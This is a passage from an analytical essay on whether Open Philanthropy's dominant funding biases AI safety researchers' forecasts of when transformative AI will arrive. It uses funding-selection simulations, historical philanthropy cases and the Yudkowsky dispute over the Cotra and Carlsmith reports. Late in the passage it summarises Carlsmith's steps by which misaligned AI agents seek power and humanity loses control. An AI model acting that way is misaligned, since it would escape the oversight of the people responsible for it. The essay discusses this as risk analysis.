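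Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, denied that it held scientists captive and said it encouraged external review. A WHO spokeswoman said the memo reflected one department's view and that the agency set its policies through committees that included scientists without Gates funding. The health policy scholar Amir Attaran called Kochi "dead right" and said that policy groups with Gates money were cowed into groupthink. But he thought scientists feared the foundation's malaria chief personally rather than the foundation, and Yamada rejected that description.

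Attaran was describing compliance. The IPTi episode is less clear, because scientists who had run trials of a treatment might defend it fiercely no matter who paid for the trials. The WHO did recommend IPTi in 2010 for areas with low resistance to the drug, so some of the people Kochi complained about may have been convinced by their data. His memo is good evidence that a senior official found the foundation's influence oppressive, but it doesn't show how many scientists said things they didn't believe.

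The criticism of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants is closer to the AI case, because it concerns the same funder. In 2019 Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, warned that heavy investment in one kind of risk, a global biological catastrophe, "may irreversibly transform the field's collective thinking". She considered such a catastrophe extremely unlikely. She also thought Open Philanthropy was absorbing much of the field's experienced research capacity and had become powerful faster than academics could examine its effects.

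Open Philanthropy accounted for a small share of all biosecurity spending. Its *Biosecurity* put the American government's spending in 2012 at nearly $6 billion and described philanthropic involvement as quite limited. Its *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* records a September 2019 grant to that centre of $20.2 million over three years, or about 0.1% of the federal figure per year. But most of the federal money was not available to academics who write about biosecurity policy, just as company spending on AI safety staff does little for a nonprofit looking for a grant. A modest sum can therefore be very influential in a small part of a large field.

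Part of the change Lentzos feared was deliberate. In a 2018 talk, *EA Global 2018 Open Philanthropy Project biosecurity update*, Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy said its early-career funding was meant to help people "relatively value aligned with our view on biosecurity" enter the field. Any resulting change in the field's views would be a selection effect.

An adviser to philanthropists replied to Lentzos that she described the same researchers as both highly talented and easily swayed by money. The adviser said that if Open Philanthropy's reasoning had convinced them, perhaps she should reconsider. That argument works only if the researchers really were convinced. The adviser also argued that every funder pushes research in some direction, and that governments tend to neglect risks beyond the next election. The point about funders is a good one, since a field without Open Philanthropy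 would still have had funders with opinions.

Someone who had talked privately with biosecurity researchers gave a different impression, that they were excited about the new money but wary of how suddenly it had changed which research could get funded. Open Philanthropy's grants had redirected some established researchers to global catastrophes, and some people in the field thought the subject was worthwhile but should not overwhelm everything else. If the redirected researchers shared that view, the money had changed their work but not their opinions.

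### The price of a new topic

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how much it costs to redirect a scientist by studying the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH runs open competitions on almost any biomedical subject and also publishes requests for applications on particular topics. A scientist whose past work is far from a requested topic has to change direction to apply.

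Myers measured that distance with an algorithm that compares the subjects of a scientist's earlier papers with those in the request, and gives more weight to rare subjects. He then modelled the probability that scientist $i$ applies to request $j$, in simplified form, as

$$P_{ij} = F(s_{ij}) + G(p_j) + \delta n_{ij} + \gamma X_j.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the scientist's past work and the request, $p_j$ is the money on offer, $n_{ij}$ is the number of rivals the scientist expects, and $X_j$ stands for other features of the request. The model also allows for fixed differences between scientists. Comparing the effects of similarity and money shows how much money it takes to get a scientist to change direction.

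It takes a lot of money to get scientists to change topics. Myers finds that they value a project one standard deviation closer to their past work as much as a fourfold increase in expected funding. An earlier version of the abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces, puts the increase at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a fairly small change in topic. For someone who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing one for the monkey relative of HIV.

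Requests mostly attract scientists who were already working on something close. The model covers more than 20 million pairings of a scientist with a request. In the versions that allow for competition, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity between the two has three to six times as much effect on the decision to apply as a one-standard-deviation increase in money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity has about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

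This counts against the fear that a rich funder can easily redirect an established field. But moving AI safety researchers is probably cheaper than Myers's figures suggest. Part of the cost in biomedicine is equipment, and single items often cost more than $100,000. Much AI safety research needs only computing time, which a new project can use as well as an old one. Many AI safety researchers are also early in their careers and have less specialised knowledge to abandon. An NIH applicant who disliked a request could enter the much larger open competitions instead, whereas a researcher who turns down Coefficient Giving's priorities has fewer other sources of funding.

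Myers's finding that it takes a lot of money to get researchers to change topics doesn't mean that it takes a lot to change their beliefs or the forecasts they state. A funder can see what someone is working on and pay for it, but it can't see their private estimate of when AI will arrive. It can only reward what people say, and writing 2030 instead of 2040 in a proposal requires no new equipment or training.

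Jason worried that researchers who change their work for a funder will later persuade themselves that the change was wise. If established researchers rarely change their work much, few of them will do this, which is slightly reassuring about their private beliefs. But little stops newcomers from choosing their first topic to suit a funder.

Researchers can also work on a topic without sharing the funder's forecast. A researcher who expects transformative AI in 2045 might accept a two-year grant to test current models because the work is interesting and they need the income. If a list of funded projects suggests that the field expects transformative AI soon, it may mostly reflect the funder's forecast.

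## How grants decide which views survive

The selection effect behind premise 3 can occur even if no organisation closes. If the people whom Coefficient Giving funds expect transformative AI soon, they will probably publish more, hire more staff and train more newcomers than people who expect it later. After some years, people who expect it soon could make up most of the field.

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) traces a similar effect through the history of a class of heart drugs, then reproduces it in a simulation.

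### The heart drugs

Most heart attacks begin with an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, so many cardiologists believed that drugs that suppressed arrhythmias would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed this in 1979, warned that the drugs sometimes made arrhythmias worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. Cardiologists around Harvard gave the drugs only to high-risk patients and judged the drugs by whether those patients survived.

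Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic. They judged a drug by whether it suppressed arrhythmias, which took days or weeks to measure, while measuring survival took years and cost far more. Drug companies funded both men and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate such drugs. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

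Researchers who still viewed anti-arrhythmic drugs favourably kept their funding, published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. By the mid-1980s, even researchers without industry money were using arrhythmia suppression to measure whether a drug worked. Then in 1989 a randomised trial, CAST, reported that the drugs sharply increased patients' risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

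Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he worked with industry. The companies didn't need to corrupt him, because they could look for someone who already used methods that suited them. But a historical case can't rule out that money made some researchers less careful without their noticing. Holman and Bruner therefore built a simulation in which funding has no direct effect on the recipient's judgement.

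### A model of 20 researchers

The 20 simulated researchers choose between no treatment (action A), which succeeds 50% of the time, and the drug (action B), which succeeds 45% of the time, so the right answer is not to treat. In each round, every researcher tries the action they currently think is better, then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

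Researchers also use different methods, so they can disagree about what counts as a success. Researcher $i$ has personal success rates drawn from normal distributions:

$$p_i^A \sim N(0.5, \sigma^2), \qquad p_i^B \sim N(0.45, \sigma^2).$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much methods vary across the field. A researcher who counts a suppressed arrhythmia as a success would have a high $p_i^B$. With a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.05, about 24% of researchers would use methods that make the drug look better than no treatment.

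Each researcher starts with between 50 and 100 trials per round. In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves and a newcomer takes their place. The newcomer's beliefs are random, but their methods come from an existing researcher, as if that person had trained them. If researcher $k$ runs $E_k$ trials per round, the chance that the newcomer copies $k$ is

$$\frac{E_k}{\sum_n E_n}.$$

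A researcher who runs twice as many trials is therefore twice as likely to train the newcomer.

In Holman and Bruner's model, industry funds every researcher whose methods give the drug a success rate more than 0.03 above its true rate of 0.45. If the rates vary across researchers with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 27% of researchers would qualify. Holman and Bruner compared grants that paid for 0, 20 and 100 extra trials per round.

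Even without industry money, the field became less reliable as methods varied more, and many runs with moderate variance ended with everyone choosing the drug. Grants that funded 20 trials made this outcome more likely, and grants that funded 100 made it more likely still. When all researchers used the same methods, industry had no effect because there were no favourable methods to select.

Suppose a field has two camps of ten members, every member runs 75 trials, and each camp's share of newcomers matches its share of the trials. Each camp then trains half of the newcomers. If a funder pays for 100 extra trials per member in one camp, that camp runs 1,750 of the field's 2,500 trials and trains 70% of newcomers. With only 20 extra trials per member, it runs 950 of 1,700 and trains about 56%.

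An advantage of six percentage points sounds harmless, but it compounds. If $q$ is the funded camp's share of researchers and $q'$ is its share of newcomers, then

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{75+F}{75} \times \frac{q}{1-q},$$

where $F$ is the number of extra trials per member. If each generation completely replaced the one before, grants worth 20 trials would raise the camp's share from 50% to 56%, 62%, 67% and then 72%. Grants worth 100 trials would raise it to 97% over the same four generations. In the simulation turnover is gradual, and it takes 1,000 rounds on average for 20 researchers to leave.

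The extra trials also affect people outside the funded camp, because everyone sees the evidence they produce. A researcher with sound methods may come to favour the drug because most of the results she reads come from people whose methods make it look better than it is. So the simulation combines two effects, in which selection changes which methods are common and the resulting evidence then persuades people.

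### A second funder that rewards output

An independent funder may fail to correct the bias. Holman and Bruner added a public science agency to their model that supported every researcher who ran more than 75 trials per round, and this made the field less accurate.

This happens because industry's grants help researchers qualify for the agency's. In these runs, industry paid for 20 extra trials and set its own threshold slightly higher, at 0.04. Starting productivity is spread evenly between 50 and 100 trials, so half of the researchers without industry money exceed the 75 trials needed for an agency grant. Researchers with industry money qualify if they start above 55, and 90% do. The agency means to reward merit but ends up favouring the researchers industry has already chosen. When the agency ignored industry-funded trials, its grants made the field more accurate.

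A foundation that judges AI safety groups by their number of papers or staff could overrate those that have already received more money from Coefficient Giving, because both numbers partly reflect that funding. It could correct for this by comparing what groups achieved per dollar.

Funders can mislead a field by choosing which studies to support, even when every study is sound. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) gives the example of Wilhelm Hueper, an asbestos researcher whose work the tobacco industry supported. Hueper was right that asbestos causes lung cancer. The industry valued his research because evidence of other causes helped it obscure the role of cigarettes. Similarly, a funder might support accurate studies, but only of the tasks on which AI is improving fastest. Anyone who relied on those studies would probably expect transformative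 AI too soon.

### A funder that has to learn whom to back

In Holman and Bruner's model, industry knows every researcher's success rates from the start, though real funders don't know in advance what a scientist will find. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, call this assumption unrealistic and suspect that it drives the result.

The simulated funder learns by trial and error. The field has 100 scientists who test a true hypothesis, and the funder wants them to reject it. Each scientist has a fixed chance of confirming the hypothesis, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.55. In each of 400 rounds, the funder chooses whom to fund, sees their results and becomes more likely to fund the scientists whose results it likes. It learns nothing about scientists it doesn't fund, so it makes half of its choices at random.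 Without this experimentation, it would fail to exploit the field.

The learning funder still shifted the consensus. In many runs it kept the scientists from ever agreeing on the truth, and when their methods varied a lot it could lead them to agree on the false answer. The simulation has no newcomers, so the bias comes entirely from whose results enter the shared evidence. The same bias could occur in a field too young to have trained a second generation.

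Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto then added another funder that chose scientists at random. This only partly counteracted the bias. The scientists took longer to agree on the truth than they did with random funding alone, and in some runs they never fully agreed. But with the random funder, their methods had to vary more before industry could lead them to the wrong answer.

For example, suppose the standard deviation is 0.1, and industry has learned to fund only the 31 scientists whose methods favour the false answer. On average, 44% of their results confirm the true hypothesis. If a random funder supports 50 scientists as well, about 51% of all funded results confirm it, just enough to point the field towards the true hypothesis. With a standard deviation of 0.15, industry can find 37 such scientists, and their methods are more extreme, so the combined figure falls to about 48%.

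Their criticism of Holman and Bruner applies less to AI forecasts. A drug company can't know in advance what a trial will find, but a philanthropist can often find out when an applicant expects transformative AI, because many researchers publish their timelines and others reveal them by what they propose to do. A funder that wanted to favor applicants who agree with it could do so from the first round of grants.

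### How well the models fit AI forecasts

Weatherall and colleagues, who study propaganda with a related model, argue that such simulations can identify processes that could occur, but that modelling alone cannot establish that they did. Neither simulation of funding includes an estimate of how strong the effect would be in AI safety, which depends on how closely the field resembles the simulated ones.

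The most obvious difference between Coefficient Giving and a drug company is motive. A drug company profits if doctors believe in its drug, whether or not the drug works, while Coefficient Giving gains nothing from a field that wrongly expects AI in 2030 and would waste a great deal of money. But the simulated bias comes from the rule that industry uses to choose researchers, and a sincere funder could use a similar rule. Grantmakers who expect AI by 2030 may find arguments for that date more convincing and fund the people who make them.

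A sincere funder has a reason to look for its own mistakes. Open Philanthropy (2023) paid $225,000 to the winners of a contest for new considerations that could influence its views on AI timelines and AI risk. The contest counts against the idea that the organisation simply rewards agreement, and no drug company in Holman and Bruner's history did anything similar. But a one-time prize for an argument doesn't fund a group of dissenters for five years or pay for them to train anyone.

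Grantmakers could also favor a forecast without preferring people who agree with them. A funder that thinks AI is likely to arrive within five years will prefer two-year projects to new research fields, and people who expect AI soon are the most eager to run short projects. Someone who expects AI in 2045 might take the job, but she would probably rather build something that matures in 2040. People who share the funder's forecast therefore receive most of the money, even if the funder judges each project fairly by that forecast.

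Evidence about AI timelines is also slow to arrive. A trial lasting a few years could have shown cardiologists that the drugs were killing people, but they still took a decade after Lown's warning to find out. No equivalent trial exists for transformative AI. If the funder expects it by 2030 and it hasn't arrived by 2031, the mistake will be fairly obvious. But if the funder expects it in 2045 and it comes sooner, the funder may discover the mistake only when AI arrives, too late for most of the work it should have funded.

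In Holman and Bruner's simulation, a researcher's methods stay fixed until they leave. AI researchers, however, can learn something from how AI performs against shorter-term forecasts before longer-term ones can be checked, and many of them revise their timelines. Kokotajlo's median forecast, for example, moved by about four decades in four years. When evidence can change one person's view that much, selecting people for their current view has a less lasting effect.

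AI companies also weaken the selection effect. If the worked example includes 20 company researchers, split evenly between the camps and running 75 trials each, the camp whose ten funded members get 100 extra trials each trains 62.5% of newcomers instead of 70%. But companies could prefer one camp themselves.

Coefficient Giving may influence newcomers more directly than industry does in the simulation. The simulated industry affects training only by making some researchers more productive, whereas Coefficient Giving pays for training programmes such as MATS. If those programmes choose mentors from groups it also funds, its preferences reach newcomers through both the programmes and the mentors. A programme that made a point of recruiting mentors with different AI timelines could offset some of this influence.

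### Choosing good reasoners

Defenders of a dominant funder can reply that it is supposed to be selective. Funding better researchers changes the average view in a field, usually for the better. An astronomy foundation, for example, shouldn't support astrologers just to maintain a range of opinion. If people who reason well about AI tend to expect it soon, then funding them will move the field toward that view, and this will be an improvement.

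In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser wrote that millions of dollars, and perhaps tens of millions, were available for right-of-centre policy work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. He said his team had searched for years but found only a few opportunities that met its standard. On this account, the funder had few right-of-centre grantees because good opportunities were scarce. A shortage of grantees who expect AI to arrive late could have the same explanation.

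The reply succeeds if grantmakers can recognise good reasoning equally well in people who disagree with them. Even a small failure to do so can skew the field. Suppose two camps each contain 20 excellent applicants. The grantmakers recognise 80% of those who share their forecast but only 60% of the others, because unfamiliar arguments take more effort to follow. They fund 16 people from the first camp and 12 from the second, so 57% of grantees share their forecast. If each later group of excellent applicants has the same mix as the people funded in the round before, that share reaches 76% by the fourth round. The field has then moved towards the funder's forecast for no good reason, even though every grantee is excellent.

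This is about the same advantage as a camp gets from 20 extra trials in Holman and Bruner's model. A funder could look for it by asking applicants for their AI timelines separately and hiding the answers from reviewers. If applicants with unfashionable timelines did better when their timelines were hidden, that would be evidence of bias. But the timeline would be hard to hide when a proposal only makes sense on one.

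### What happened when Good Ventures withdrew

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced it would stop funding several small areas, which together received less than 5% of its annual grants. It said it was working on too many strategies for its capacity, and that the choice did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. Good Ventures made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff.

Neither organisation published a list of the areas, but grantees and donors identified work on wild animals and on farmed shrimp and insects. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, added in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures* that his staff had been interested in research on whether digital minds could have moral status, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. He described such heavy reliance on one funder as "a structural risk".

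Moskovitz explained the cuts in the discussion below Berger's post, and none of his reasons concerned when AI would arrive. He felt responsible for whatever his money supported, lacked the time to evaluate it all and expected some of it to cause trouble. The cuts therefore fell on areas that combined "low conviction + highest pain potential". He accepted that he was giving up some valuable work.

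Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, thought the policy did select for opinions. He called it a blacklist of "methods, associations or conclusions" and objected that it excluded Lightcone despite its work on AI safety. Moskovitz replied that he was reducing the controversies he had to deal with, and that he couldn't know every grantee well enough to do this precisely. Both accounts can be true, because a donor who avoids controversy will also avoid some conclusions.

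Habryka also said that Open Philanthropy was very hesitant to fund right-leaning groups. Others disagreed, citing grants such as those to the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian origins, for work on immigration. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and support research on digital minds. This suggests that Good Ventures' earlier limits had excluded some political views. It also shows that a funder can reverse a selection rule in little over a year, although the reversal would not have helped any group that had closed in the meantime.

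Several grantees described what happened to them in replies to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* Open Philanthropy had supplied 80–90% of the Shrimp Welfare Project's money, and The Navigation Fund agreed to cover the gap through 2026. It made the same promise for insect welfare work at Rethink Priorities, but other research there on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. The Arthropoda Foundation, which formed to help scientists who had lost grants for insect research, had replaced only part of the money.

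Wild Animal Initiative lost a funder that provided more than half of its budget. *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* describes The Navigation Fund's commitment to wild animal groups as non-binding. Even so, Wild Animal Initiative was growing by late 2025. *Funding priorities for Wild Animal Initiative in 2026* gives a budget of about $3.8 million for 2025 and a target of $4.1 million for 2026. The group still had to raise $267,000 of that target.

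Lightcone also survived the loss of its Open Philanthropy funding. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records almost $3 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong. The funding then ended altogether, although Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes Lightcone as saying that most of the Open Philanthropy staff who worked on AI safety still thought LessWrong well worth funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund continued its support, and a later public appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, raised at least $1.46 million towards a goal of $2 million.

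Even after losing the dominant funder's support, Lightcone worked on the website for *AI 2027*, and so helped to publicise one of the best-known forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon.

These cases are mild evidence against premise 3, since the organisations mostly found money elsewhere. But organisations that closed are likely to be missing from this evidence, because they have nobody left to answer a question on a forum. Good Ventures also cut only a small part of its giving, and one new donor could fill much of the gap. No donor could easily replace Coefficient Giving's funding if it withdrew from a large part of AI safety.

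Some of the cuts affected recruitment. Leaf, which worked with high-school students, was short of money partly because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding community-building aimed at minors. *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group* explains that Open Philanthropy also decided to move its funding of effective altruist student groups elsewhere, partly because Good Ventures wanted fewer strategies, and ones that took less energy to run. Established groups can live on their reserves or appeal to their supporters, but accounts of the cuts will miss the students who never hear of a field.

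### The MacArthur Foundation and nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from nuclear security was much larger relative to its field. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) estimated that private philanthropists gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues, of which MacArthur supplied about $15 million, or 32%. That share is well below Coefficient Giving's share of listed AI safety funding.

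The MacArthur Foundation told grantees in February 2021 that it would leave, and then spent roughly $30 million over three years to ease the transition. Its *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* says that it saw no "line of sight" to its goals within the period it had set. Grantees thought the period was too short. In Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, Daryl Kimball, who ran the Arms Control Association, says it can be unrealistic to expect a transformation in five or ten years. Governments and experts had been working on one of the foundation's main goals since the 1960s.

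MacArthur based the decision on whether slow work would succeed before a deadline, much as a funder that expects AI in 2029 would judge a doctoral programme. But MacArthur's deadline did not come from an AI timeline; the foundation chose it and could have extended it.

Toma predicted "a massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". She had worked in the field for more than 15 years and was also appealing to new donors. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) gives a less dramatic picture. Nearly half of the ten central organisations that MacArthur supported during the transition had found some replacement money by 2024. Most were anxious but hopeful about the future, a couple were confident, and a couple thought their organisation or the whole field was in crisis. The head of another group told Inside Philanthropy that its finances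 were very stable and that it would adjust.

MacArthur had spent $5.5 million of its final grants on bringing new people and perspectives into the field. A few grantees then noticed that women and people of colour who had recently arrived were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The same people had led the field for decades, and newcomers struggled to establish themselves. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, every researcher is equally likely to leave. But if newcomers are more likely to leave when money runs short, a funding cut can return a field to its older views even if the funder doesn't favour them.

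Replacement money can also change a field. Longview expected to give around $10 million a year to nuclear security, which would leave a gap of only $5 million. Toma pointed out that a donor who wanted the field to focus more on global catastrophes would have unusually large influence during the transition. Funding could therefore mostly recover but go to people with different priorities.

There seems to be no public case of an AI safety group closing because its funder disagreed with its timeline. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because funders rarely publish their reasons for rejecting an applicant, and a group that never receives its first grant leaves almost no record. The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders shows that selection by funders has not removed later forecasts from the field, but such selection could still have made them less common. To find out, someone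 would need the timelines of both rejected and successful applicants, and the scores reviewers gave their work.

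## The dispute over Open Philanthropy's past timelines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believes a funder's bad forecast has already damaged the field. In December 2025 he posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, accusing Open Philanthropy of having expected AI too late and underestimated its danger. He asked readers to prove him wrong, and many tried, including the man who had run Open Philanthropy's AI grantmaking.

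Yudkowsky says that before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy based its funding decisions on the beliefs that the median date for human-level AI was at least 30 years away and that the chance of "utter AI ruin" was 10% or less. He doesn't claim that everyone there held these beliefs. He recalls staff telling him that two reports, by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, represented the organisation's view, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those premises. If he remembers correctly, applicants had a clear incentive to go along with those premises.

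His test is whether people who expected AI sooner, or thought ruin more likely, had power over substantial funding. He would also accept evidence that Open Philanthropy put its reputation behind their views. He doesn't count internal debate or forum posts by mid-level employees. In a later reply, he explains that he also excludes opinions voiced after ChatGPT's release, because by then nobody lost status by expecting AI soon.

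Yudkowsky also refuses to count public statements that AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compares them to an expert in an expensive suit telling passengers on a sinking ship that it has a 10% chance of going down within the week. The comparison works for publicity, since people who hear "10%" may well relax, but it works less well for grants, because a 10% chance of something terrible can be reason enough to spend most of a budget on preventing it.

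### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report estimates when someone could afford to train a transformative AI. Training takes a huge number of arithmetic operations. Better algorithms reduce the number required, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets increase the number a developer can buy. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year $t$ when

$$\frac{C_{2020}}{k(t)} \le A(t).$$

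Here $C_{2020}$ is the number of operations required with 2020 methods, $k(t)$ is the improvement in algorithms since then, and $A(t)$ is the largest number of operations anyone can afford. Nobody knew $C_{2020}$, so Cotra estimated it from six comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the report's title.

| Anchor | What training is assumed to resemble | Median operations required in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
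| Lifetime | A human brain growing up | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets quick feedback on its tasks | 10³¹ |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with very slow feedback | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

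The medians differ by a factor of ten trillion, so the forecast depends heavily on how much weight each anchor gets. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power required every two to three and a half years, until they ran out of room to improve. At that rate, algorithmic progress would take 20 to 35 years to make up for a 1,000-fold error, though cheaper chips and larger budgets would shorten the wait.

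The report estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in the wiki page *Open Philanthropy Project*. He noted that Open Philanthropy called the report informal, though it was 169 pages long and likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

Daniel Kokotajlo changed the parameters he thought were wrong in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. He still called her report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines. Yudkowsky objected that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, people must be starting from an intuition and choosing parameters to fit it. Kokotajlo agreed that people often do this, but said that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Readers who merely deferred to Cotra came away with 2050, 20 years later than the date Kokotajlo reached by following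 her reasoning.

Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, defended the method but not its exact dates. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he accepted that the model treats computing power as the only major obstacle to transformative AI, which it probably isn't. He used the model to rule out extreme views, and gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, a 50% chance by 2060 and a two-in-three chance by 2100.

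This supports part of Yudkowsky's account. He recalled that leaders who disagreed with Cotra mostly expected AI later than she did, and Karnofsky's median was about a decade later than hers. Karnofsky's opinion also mattered more than most. He was directing Moskovitz's money, and Moskovitz agreed that Karnofsky had had a lot of leverage on AI safety.

Cotra (2022) then shortened her timelines in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, raising the chance of transformative AI to 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036 and moving her median to about 2040. Progress had surprised her, she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, and she thought that training on short tasks might be enough. That last change matters a great deal because the model's short-horizon anchor requires ten million times fewer operations than its long-horizon one. She published the update in August 2022, three months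 before ChatGPT. Yudkowsky uses her work as his main evidence, but by his own cutoff date her median was 18 years away.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened:

1. Building capable AI agents that plan strategically becomes feasible (65%).
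2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some misaligned agents seek power in damaging ways (65%).
5. This grows until humanity has lost control (40%).
6. Losing control is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%.

Yudkowsky calls this a "multiple stage fallacy". Anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, especially if they forget how much each step, once it has happened, should raise their estimate of the next. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five steps does raise his estimate from 5% to 12%, which is above Yudkowsky's threshold. But using many steps isn't a fallacy in itself. To show that Carlsmith committed one, a critic has to say which of his six probabilities is too low.

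Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, also before ChatGPT's release. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research said he had thought the original estimate was silly, and that most people working on Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants at the time had higher estimates.

### Whether dissenters had power over money

Shlegeris's reply, in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, comes closest to meeting Yudkowsky's test. He believes that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money funded work aimed at futures where AI arrives sooner and is more dangerous than the two beliefs imply. He says that many staff had shorter timelines, and that even those who didn't thought grants could make the most difference if AI came early. As evidence, he cites a 2016 post in which Karnofsky said that AI would not have been such a high priority if he had thought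 the chance of it arriving within 20 years was below 10%.

A long median is compatible with short-term bets. Suppose that AI arrives by 2036 with probability $p$, that one grant is worth $v_s$ only if it does, and that another is worth $v_l$ only if it doesn't. The early bet is better when

$$\frac{v_s}{v_l} > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If $p$ is 10%, the early bet has to be more than nine times as valuable when it succeeds, and if $p$ is 20%, more than four times. Grants could plausibly differ that much in value if hardly anyone else was preparing for early AI, but no one in the discussion, including Shlegeris, checked how many of the old grants were early bets.

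Karnofsky describes the same approach in his reply, saying he spent significant time between 2016 and 2022 asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left, and whether it was already doing it. He compares himself to a trader who has to decide what to buy and how to hedge but doesn't need a full probability distribution over next year's share price. He thinks following the advice of people with short timelines would often have made the grants worse, because many of those people wanted less policy work and treated money spent as a measure of success.

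This is a good defence of the decisions, but it doesn't quite answer Yudkowsky's question, which was whether dissenters had power. Karnofsky took early AI seriously, but his own median was 2060. Someone who thought AI by 2030 was likely would presumably have hedged less and spent faster. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, Cotra (2021) wrote that the difference between 2050 and 2032 was a big deal and would change Open Philanthropy's priorities, so the date still mattered despite the organisation's hedging. Open Philanthropy has since admitted that it was slow to expand its technical safety grants. A timeline that was too long could explain this, but so could a shortage of grantmakers.

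Yudkowsky replied to Shlegeris that grants made "just in case" tend to produce papers that do more harm than good. That may be true, but it's a complaint about the quality of the work, whereas he had asked who controlled the money.

The evidence on publicity is mixed. Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, wrote in August 2022, before the cutoff, that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Readers of Yudkowsky's post offered this remark as a counterexample, and it did reject the number he attributes to Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky was unimpressed and compared it to the expert on the sinking ship.

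Open Philanthropy's Tom Davidson also had a model that implied much shorter timelines than Cotra's. An engineer who worked on it says the basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and the report was essentially finished before ChatGPT's release, though Davidson published it two months afterwards. A cynic could say the organisation waited until short timelines were respectable, but a former grantee replied that a large bureaucracy could hardly notice the change in mood, alter its policy and polish a long report in eight weeks.

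Another participant remembers a confidential talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy who took short timelines seriously but didn't want to say so in public. They feared outsiders would conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. If this was common, the published forecasts, which were the only ones most researchers could defer to, were later than what some insiders believed.

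### What other people believed

Several replies show only that other people had shorter timelines, which Yudkowsky had already said would not surprise him. His charge also covered effective altruists in Oxford, and the replies answer that part better. In 2017, Toby Ord asked eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, to plot their probability distributions for when human-level AI would arrive, without seeing each other's answers. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so six of the eight were less than 30 years away. This is good evidence against Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford, but it isn't evidence about the people who controlled Open Philanthropy's grants.

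William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered that close advisers to Open Philanthropy had timelines of 10 to 20 years in 2017, and that people around the organisation generally expected AI sooner than Cotra forecast in her report. This is somewhat more relevant because advisers can influence grants without approving them. But MacAskill was recalling this eight years later, and he didn't name a grant that the advisers had changed.

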